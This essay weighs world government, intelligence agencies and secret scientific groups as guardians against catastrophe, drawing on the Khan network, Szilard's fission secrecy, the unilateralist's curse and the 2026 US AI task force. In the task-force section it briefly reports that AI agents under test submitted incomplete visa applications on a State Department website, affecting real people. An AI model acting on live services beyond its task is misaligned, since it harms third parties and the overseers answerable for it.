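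A world government would do better on long-term vision in at least one respect. It would not have to renegotiate a treaty whenever a member changed its government, and it could enforce the same ban for a century. That permanence is valuable when the policy is good, but it would protect a bad policy equally well. Bostrom also expects such a distant institution to be prone to bureaucratic sclerosis.

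The greatest advantage of a world government may be that it could delay a dangerous technology while scientists studied the risk. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders would have wanted to stop, but might well have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A world government with no enemy to race against could wait the ten years. It could also order every AI developer to hand over test results, which the UN's scientific panel on AI cannot do.

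A world government might still judge the results badly. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book containing Caplan's chapter, highlights his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously. People who fear their superiors do not report bad news, as happened during the Great Leap Forward. A democratic world government would suffer less from this, but it would still be the main source of funding and permission for scientists everywhere. The physicists who corrected the first collider safety reviews could do so partly because they did not work for the laboratory. A world government would have to fund critics it could not dismiss and let them publish when they thought it was wrong.

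## Intelligence services as guardians against catastrophe

Most large countries already have intelligence services, while nobody has ever built a world government. The United States alone spends roughly 100 billion dollars a year on intelligence, more than a thousand times the budget of the international chemical weapons inspectors.

### The case for them

A government or terrorist group that is secretly making a weapon won't report it to the United Nations, so it is the job of intelligence services to discover it. They intercept messages, photograph buildings from orbit and pay insiders for information. They also employ engineers and biologists who can judge whether a purchase of pumps or fermenters makes sense for the factory that ordered it.

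Intelligence services can act quickly and without a public vote. American law lets the president approve a covert operation in a written order called a finding and, in the most sensitive cases, tell only eight members of Congress beforehand. Officers might then recruit a supplier, divert a shipment or sabotage a machine. The Security Council would have to vote on any comparable action, and the target would probably learn of it before it happened.

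Intelligence services are suited to dangers that begin with a secret plan, such as a small group developing a dangerous germ or a state preparing a surprise attack. They are of little use against climate change, because governments already know who is burning coal but disagree about who should stop.

### How the Khan network fell

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate out the form needed for a bomb. He took the designs home and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received plans for a bomb.

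American and British intelligence first had to work out who was selling what. The Butler Review, an official British inquiry published in 2004, says that by 2000 British analysts had linked Khan to enrichment equipment going to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. The agencies also recruited people inside the business. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at a factory making centrifuge parts in Malaysia, later said he had been helping the CIA.

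In October 2003 a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying five containers of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Its owners diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the American and British governments, and officials there removed the containers. Libya had been talking secretly with the two governments since March about giving up its weapons programmes, and after the seizure it let their experts in. In December it publicly renounced nuclear and chemical weapons, and it then handed over equipment and documents that showed what Khan had sold.

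Pakistan could no longer protect Khan completely. He confessed on television in February 2004, but the president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

It's hard to say how much the seizure influenced Libya, because Muammar Gaddafi also wanted an end to sanctions and had just watched the United States invade Iraq. But the operation did break up the network, which no treaty inspector had come close to doing.

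It also came very late, about 16 years after Khan's network began selling to Iran, which based its first centrifuges on his designs. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to act against Khan, in 1975 and 1986, because it wanted to keep watching him. Watching a network reveals its customers but lets them keep receiving goods. This can be a reasonable gamble with centrifuges, which take years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but a single delivery of a contagious germ could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

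### Three wrong estimates

The Khan investigation was about a known technology. Intelligence services have had more trouble judging a rival's progress on a new one.

In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might just possibly have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was most likely. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September the CIA repeated the 1953 date, although an American aircraft over the North Pacific had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

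The CIA had hardly any sources inside the Soviet atomic bomb programme, so its analysts based their estimates of its progress on what they thought the country lacked, above all uranium ore. They underestimated how much ore it was getting from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They also didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which allowed Soviet designers to copy a bomb that had already worked.

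The mistake about Soviet germ weapons lasted much longer. Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, especially after an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some eminent American scientists found this plausible. But even the suspicious agencies badly underestimated the size of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that was developing plague and other diseases as weapons.

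From a satellite, a germ-weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory, and it may make vaccines as well. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and American analysts may also have assumed that Soviet generals thought the same. Biopreparat had existed for some 15 years before Pasechnik exposed it, and it might have stayed hidden for several more if he had not defected.

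The third error was an overestimate. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They warned that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody intervened. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

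Much of the evidence about germ weapons came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories. The nuclear case relied partly on a shipment of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, but centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Saddam Hussein added to the confusion because he wanted Iran to believe he might still be dangerous.

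An earlier underestimate helps to explain this overestimate. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's bomb programme had been far more advanced than American agencies had realised. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again, so when they found little evidence in 2002, they took it as a sign of good concealment. A guardian against catastrophe would always be under the same pressure, because people remember an agency that missed a bomb, and this gives its analysts a strong reason to overestimate later threats.

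UN inspectors came much closer to the truth about Iraq, with some help from governments' tips. In March 2003, after about three months of inspections, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Unlike the CIA's analysts, his staff could go into the buildings.

### How often are analysts right?

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often intelligence analysts are right, because correct forecasts don't prompt inquiries. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) used a fairer sample, comparing 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened.

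The Canadian analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. They were also well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave were close to how often the events actually happened. When they erred, they were usually too cautious, giving an 80 per cent chance to events they could safely have called almost certain. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. However, the analysts mostly chose their own questions, and some of those were easy.

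IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested forecasters in a more controlled way. From 2011 to 2015 it paid university teams to compete at predicting world events, such as whether a leader would fall or a ceasefire would hold. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers who had no access to secrets. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's best forecasters did about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret data.

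The 30 per cent figure is famous but rather shaky. In a 2022 review, the researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out that the comparison didn't separate the forecasters from the method of combining their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project used an algorithm designed for the purpose, whereas the analysts traded on an internal prediction market that seems to have had few active users. Some of the 30 per cent may therefore be due to the algorithm. Even so, access to secrets gave the analysts no obvious advantage.

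Both bodies of evidence mostly concern ordinary political events over periods of months to about a year, so we can learn very little from them about rare dangers. Suppose an agency gives each of 1,500 unrelated disasters a one in 10,000 chance, when the real chance is ten times higher, at one in 1,000. There is still about a 22 per cent chance (0.999<sup>1500</sup>) that none of them happens, in which case the agency's record will look perfect.

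Good short-range forecasters also disagree with specialists about distant dangers. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely a catastrophe was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 9 per cent among the forecasters and 20 per cent among the specialists, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both figures are worryingly high, but nobody can yet say which group to trust more.

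### Warnings that serve one country

Even an accurate warning may achieve little if other governments think it serves the interests of the country that issued it. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British agencies warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine and published much of their intelligence. French and German officials doubted that a full invasion was coming, partly because they remembered that the same two governments had been wrong about Iraq. Their doubts were understandable but mistaken, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, who was in Kyiv when the invasion began, had to escape by road.

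An agency's own government may also find the truth inconvenient. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghans who were fighting Soviet troops. From 1985 American law made aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until 1989, while evidence of Khan's progress grew. Bush refused in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. An international agency would have had political pressures of its own, but it would not have needed Pakistan's help in the Afghan war.

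Legitimacy is as big a problem as neutrality, because only a service's own country oversees it. The US Congress created permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigators found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and had spied on Americans. The committees' members answer to American voters. Foreigners may suffer most of the harm from an operation, but they have no vote and usually no court that will hear them.

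The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows how much harm intelligence operations can do. In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign, hoping to get DNA from the people in bin Laden's compound. News of the campaign seemed to confirm an old rumour that vaccination was a Western plot. Militants murdered polio vaccinators, and vaccination rates fell most where Islamist parties were popular. The CIA had weakened defences against epidemics while pursuing one terrorist, and Pakistani voters had no way to punish those responsible. In 2014 the White House announced that the agency would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

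### The record of covert action

Acting without a public vote is an advantage only if the action works. The largest body of evidence concerns attempts to replace foreign governments. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts and six open ones during the Cold War. Only about two in five of the covert attempts brought a US-backed government to power.

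Even successful operations often disappointed. O'Rourke found that the new governments did not reliably serve American interests, and that the targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards. Many of these countries were already unstable, so the operations may not be the only cause.

The Khan operation went much better than most of the cases O'Rourke studied, but stopping one shipment is a smaller job than overthrowing a government. An agency trying to stop a hostile state from building a doomsday weapon might well conclude that it had to remove the leader who ordered it, and most attempts to do that have failed.

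### Looking twenty years ahead

The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published an unclassified report called *Global Trends* roughly every four years from 1997 to 2021. Each edition covered the next 15 to 20 years.

Some of the warnings in Global Trends were very good. The 2008 edition described a new, highly contagious respiratory disease that might emerge in a crowded area, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia, and spread around the world before governments could stop it. The 2017 edition imagined a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced travel. COVID-19 arrived about three years earlier than that, and the United States still ran short of masks and tests. Global Trends described the danger, but nobody was responsible for acting on its warnings.

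In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the office that produced the reports. Her office claimed that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. Even if that was true, closing the office would not correct the draft. The group was responsible for thinking twenty years ahead, but nothing protected it from being closed by an official who had been in her job for six months.

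### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, would also lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The force was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton had been a Wall Street lawyer and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had no background in the technology industry, as The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) noted.

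Despite its name, the force is a temporary committee. Its vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) first reported this in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The committee's recommendations are therefore due around mid-February 2027.

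The task force has not received any new power to stop a dangerous AI project. The White House account of its first meeting mentioned no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would punish any wrongdoing (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The members asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models.

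In one of the force's early cases, a minor but awkward one, AI agents that Anthropic was testing between May and August 2026 submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton told the company to help those affected repair their systems, and that he used the case to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders had also warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". It wasn't clear what the force could do to a company that was late, since companies had no general legal duty to notify it.

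On 3 December, members of the force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps are useful if the companies take them, but they are ordinary regulatory work and don't require an intelligence service.

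The choice of an intelligence chief matters more for neutrality. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said the day before his appointment, and he argued that an American lead would make it easier to deal with the dangers. He had already rejected calls for a pause because other countries would continue. The agencies he oversees want the technology too. In June Trump had signed a memorandum to speed up its use by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported. If Clayton warned that a Chinese model was unsafe, Beijing would suspect that he was trying to slow a competitor and would have reason to wonder whether he would say the same about an American model.

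Long-term vision is also doubtful. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A future president could ignore the force's recommendations on taking office.

### Can anyone else keep the secrets?

Supporters of the agencies can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that there is no alternative, because some discoveries are too dangerous to publish. If a company found a way to break the codes that protect banks and armies, it could not safely post the method online or send it to 193 governments. It would need to tell an organization with mathematicians who could understand the method and facilities to store it securely.

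On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, announced that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in modern encryption. A US official declined to identify the companies, and the details stayed secret, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

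This was in many ways how such a discovery should be handled. The companies knew whom to tell, the NSA had the expertise to check their work, and the people at risk learned what to do without criminals learning how to attack them.

The public explanation was much less successful. The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA also said, in a joint statement with two other agencies, that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Both statements could be true, because a weakness can be serious without being easy to exploit yet. But a bank could not tell from them how quickly it needed to act. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts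 saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These experts could not examine the secret findings.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American banks might help it read foreign messages. It has made the wrong choice before, when it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying for years without telling Microsoft, which left other Windows users exposed. The agency then lost control of EternalBlue, the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and somebody published it in April 2017. The following month the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

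The EternalBlue leak seriously weakens the claim that only security agencies can be trusted with such secrets. So does the case of Klaus Fuchs, who stole the design of the atomic bomb from one of the most closely guarded projects in history. Civilian institutions leak too, and there is no good count of which leak more. But these cases show that a secret isn't necessarily safe just because an intelligence service holds it.

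Handling dangerous secrets requires vetted people and secure buildings, but the people who judge the danger don't have to work for a spy agency. The centrifuge specialists who were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes had security clearances and worked for the Department of Energy. The 2002 US intelligence estimate recorded their dissent, but its main conclusion stayed the same.

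## Secret groups that act on everyone's behalf

Perhaps the people who judge a dangerous discovery don't have to work for a spy agency or any other part of a government. A few scientists could recognise a danger, agree on a response and carry it out without telling anyone.

Such a group could act as soon as its members understood the problem, without persuading a parliament or 193 governments. It could keep the dangerous knowledge among people who already had it. Its members could also do unpopular things without voters punishing them, because the public wouldn't know who they were.

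The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard showed how early a private person can see a danger. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs, so he knew where the idea might lead. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret.

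Governments were much slower. When Szilard and two friends explained the chain reaction to an American committee in October 1939, an army officer told them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee promised $6,000, which became available the following spring.

### The Bund and the Open Conspiracy

Szilard also had a plan for putting such far-sighted people in charge of public affairs. He called it the Bund, German for "league", and dated the idea to the mid-1920s, when he was working in Berlin. *Moonshine*, the first chapter of Richard Rhodes's (1986) history of the atomic bomb, quotes from the proposal. The Bund would find the most gifted young people early, teach them to think independently and educate them together, until they formed "a spiritual leadership class" that could renew itself.

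Members of Szilard's Bund would get burdens instead of wealth or glory. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), many would take a vow of celibacy, and they would work their way into key positions in society's main institutions. They would belong to cells of 30 to 40 people, which Szilard expected to decide by fair majorities. He thought the Bund might influence public affairs without any constitutional position, or even replace government and parliament.

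The public would have found it hard to see what the Bund's members were doing, and harder still to remove them, even though the plan did not require secrecy. The plan also depended on choosing the right people, and Szilard's proposal began by supposing that "we possessed a magical spell" for recognising the best individuals. An examination can identify good physicists, but nobody has a test for who will stay honest after forty years of unaccountable influence. Because the members would educate their own successors, they could easily pass on their mistakes.

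Wells had considered a secret version of the idea before Szilard did. In *The World Set Free*, the 1914 novel that impressed Szilard, a scientist frightened by his own discovery imagines a "secret association of wise men" who will guard it until the world is ready. Wells (1928) dropped the secrecy in *The Open Conspiracy*, his tract on world government. He wished he could put his plan "before every mind in the world" and ask each reader to say where it was wrong.

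Wells still relied on an elite. He believed that a devoted minority, "the salt of the earth", had always upheld the standards that everyone else followed, and that it would lead the movement towards a world community, beginning with explanation and propaganda. In *What Are We To Do With Our Lives?*, a later version of the book, he admitted that it was hard to describe the people who stood in the way without implying that "we", a circle around the writer, were above them. This conceit remained, but because the movement was open, the people he described could answer him.

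Szilard read the tract in 1928 and went to London the next year to meet Wells. In 1930 he gathered some acquaintances, mostly young physicists, to begin banding together. The Bund never formed, but in 1939 he organised a conspiracy with a much narrower aim.

### The physicists try to keep a secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released at least two new neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the result might be a bomb. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether each split released that many.

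Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the research in Paris, and warned him that physicists might have to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but said nothing about secrecy. The French reasonably concluded that secrecy was Szilard's private project.

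By mid-March the Columbia physicists had detected the new neutrons. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller wanted to keep this secret. Fermi disagreed, but he was outvoted two to one and gave way, saying that "after all this is a democracy" and he would accept the majority's wish. They then learned that Joliot's team had just published the same discovery.

But nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, a number that would largely determine whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard's circle proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to get credit for being first, while editors delayed printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

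Many people agreed. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support in Britain. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that such a bomb would work or that anyone could keep the secret. A rival team in Washington promised to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, joined too.

Joliot refused because he and his colleagues disliked secrecy in principle and expected somebody to break the agreement. If they published second, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had already mistakenly credited their discovery to the Washington team. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

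On 7 April they sent the journal *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. After it appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium.

The Columbia group gave up as well, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the unpublished results, and he concluded that they had leaked. He did not know that Szilard had told Goldhaber about them and sworn him to secrecy.

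Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, although he also tried to use it as leverage by proposing to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, now known as plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

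In June 1940 two physicists in Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the discovery of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They had not noticed that their work was relevant to fission. Protests against the publication helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee was censoring papers on the whole subject in the United States, without any government involvement.

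### What the silence achieved

The most important secret may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of his department, sided with Szilard.

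In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Later research makes that less likely, though still possible. The historian Mark Walker found that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain the result. Army officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. Even with a reactor, Germany would have needed a vast industrial programme to make a bomb, and it never started one.

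In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from the foreign scientific journals he looked through. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

The gap in published research was easy to see. TIME reported that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. The physicists could have filled the gap with misleading papers, but these would also have misled their own colleagues.

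The missing articles contributed less to the Soviet bomb than some accounts suggest. More than a year before Flyorov's letter, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the Soviet government to study military uses of uranium, relying mostly on research published abroad. Soviet spies also reported on the Western work. The physicists' earlier publications probably helped the Soviet Union at least as much as their later silence did.

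### Asking for silence means sharing the secret

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard discovers how to make a bomb from everyday materials and wants the physicists most likely to make the same discovery to stop publishing. Few will listen if he gives no reason, but explaining would spread the knowledge he is trying to contain.

The real physicists faced a milder version of this dilemma. McMillan and Abelson published a dangerous result because nobody had told them why it was dangerous. Szilard could safely explain the problem to Turner and Goldhaber because neither could build a bomb at home. If bombs had been easy to make, everyone he recruited would have been able to destroy a city.

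Facts about nature are also hard to keep secret because other people can discover them. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued at the time that there was "no secret to be kept". A secret group can therefore gain time, but somebody has to use it to build a defence or negotiate an agreement, and both usually require telling more people.

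### Ten well-meaning groups

If several groups can each take the same drastic step on their own, the one that judges it most favourably will decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016).

Suppose each group is deciding whether to release a vaccine that spreads by itself from person to person. The release has a true value to the world of minus 1, so nobody should do it. Each group honestly estimates this value, with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A group releases the vaccine if its estimate is above zero.

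A single group will act wrongly if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If there are ten groups with independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.841<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82

or 82 per cent. None of the groups has to be reckless or malicious.

If the ten groups averaged their estimates before deciding, their errors would mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the average would be 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the average would be above zero less than one time in a thousand. Secret groups can't do this because they don't know about one another.

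Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to what the others would decide, or at least demand stronger evidence before acting alone. To bring the combined risk from ten groups back down to 16 per cent, each could act only if its estimate was above about 1.1. But a secret group would have to guess how many others there were before setting its threshold.

This argument has two limits. Ten groups that had read the same papers and made the same mistakes would be little worse than one. Having more groups is also an advantage when the act is good. If the vaccine's true value were plus 1, a single group would wrongly hold back 16 per cent of the time, while at least one of ten independent groups would almost certainly act. But when the act is bad and cannot be undone, one group's mistake is enough to cause the harm, even if the other nine judge correctly.

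In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their fission research secret. From Szilard's point of view, Frédéric Joliot undid the others' restraint by publishing. It's still hard to say whether Szilard was right. Joliot's paper alerted German scientists, but it also led the British physicist George Thomson to warn his government. Two years later a British report persuaded the American government to take the atomic bomb seriously.

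### How many people can keep a secret?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how long conspiracies can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He was mainly interested in whether thousands of people could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. For a group of constant size, his formula is

L = 1 − e<sup>−t(1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>)</sup>

Here L is the chance that someone inside exposes the secret within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes's lowest estimate of p, about four in a million, came from the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

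With this value, a group of 100 has a 0.4 per cent chance of exposure over ten years, and a group of 100,000 has a 97 per cent chance.

The contrast is much more reliable than the numbers. Grimes used only three cases, all of them exposed, because he couldn't count conspiracies that nobody had discovered. This probably made conspiracies look leakier than they are. One case was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It was hardly a secret, because doctors had published reports on it in medical journals.

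Another error is in the opposite direction. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff, knew about its programme. If only 300 knew, p would be 100 times higher, and a group of 100 would have a 33 per cent chance of exposure over ten years. The formula also assumes that secrets escape only through insiders, but Flyorov was not an insider.

### Too small to act, too large to hide

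A small group is easier to hide but can do less. A hundred people can withhold some papers or perhaps sabotage a laboratory, but they can't inspect every laboratory in the world or mass-produce a vaccine. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and only a government could have paid them.

Szilard decided that the United States had to build the bomb before Germany did. He needed the government's money, and once officials took the project seriously, they took control of it. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, put him under surveillance. In 1945 Szilard told James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, that scientists should advise the Cabinet on how to use the bomb. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" made an unfavourable impression on him.

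Palladium contrasts him with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research. Bush also began by going around the usual channels, with a small group of scientists and a ten-minute meeting with President Roosevelt. But he then worked for the president, and got an enormous organisation in exchange for leaving policy, including the organisation's purpose, to politicians and generals.

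Szilard had more influence after the war, when he worked in the open. He campaigned successfully for civilians rather than the army to control American atomic energy, and he helped found several organisations that still exist. In *Are We on the Road to War?*, a speech he gave at nine American colleges and universities, Szilard (1962) tried to find out whether enough people would support a new political movement, one very different from the Bund. Supporters would give 2 per cent of their income to election campaigns.

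### Could a secret group have the right to act?

Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace*. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its principle would defeat itself once everyone knew it. He reasoned that a plan can provoke resistance from everybody only if it threatens everybody. He also saw that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because a ruler too strong to fear resistance can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

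A government can publish the law that permits surprise police raids without publishing the date of each one, and citizens can then argue about the law. The test should require only this kind of openness, because a stricter reading would rule out every surprise raid. Breit's committee came fairly close to meeting this version. Editors and leading scientists knew that it existed and what it was for, even though they could not print the papers it held back. A wholly hidden group fails even this version, because outsiders don't know about its rules and so can't debate them.

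A defender might answer that the group hides only from the few people who would misuse its knowledge, and that nearly everyone else would approve if they knew. This is a serious argument, especially in a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. But the group would be guessing what everyone would approve of, and it would never have to find out whether it was right.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick went much further in defending secrecy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone, and that those consequences can depend on who knows about the action. Suppose a scientist lies about an experiment to stop others from repeating it. If people learned that scientists told such lies, they might stop believing safety reports, so the lie may do good only if it stays secret. Sidgwick accepted the awkward conclusion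 that people should also keep fairly secret the doctrine that secrecy can make an action right.

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides people into an enlightened few who know the real reasons for the rules and a majority they manage. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article, arguing that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must accept that secrecy is sometimes right.

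A single act by an honest person in an extreme situation may be right, but it does not follow that a permanent secret organisation would be. Such an organisation would have to recruit, raise money and deceive people for years, and its members would be judging their own case whenever they decided that a situation was extreme enough to justify acting.

### Nobody to say it is wrong

A secret group can learn of its mistakes only from its own members. The reviews of particle colliders, by contrast, improved because outsiders could read them and find mistakes. Even the physicists who secretly calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere answered to a government.

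Members who have doubts can't speak publicly without exposing the secret, and if they leave, only the more convinced members remain. Szilard's circle was lucky to include Fermi, who argued with him for more than a year. A group that recruited only people who already agreed with its plan would have no such critic.

The worst result of this isolation was probably Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader expected an apocalypse and taught that killing people could benefit the victims spiritually. Members with degrees in science and medicine secretly made nerve gas. In 1989 members murdered a follower who wanted to leave. In 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Outsiders often can't tell a wise secret group from a deluded one until it acts, even when the two are as morally different as Szilard's friends and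 Aum Shinrikyo.

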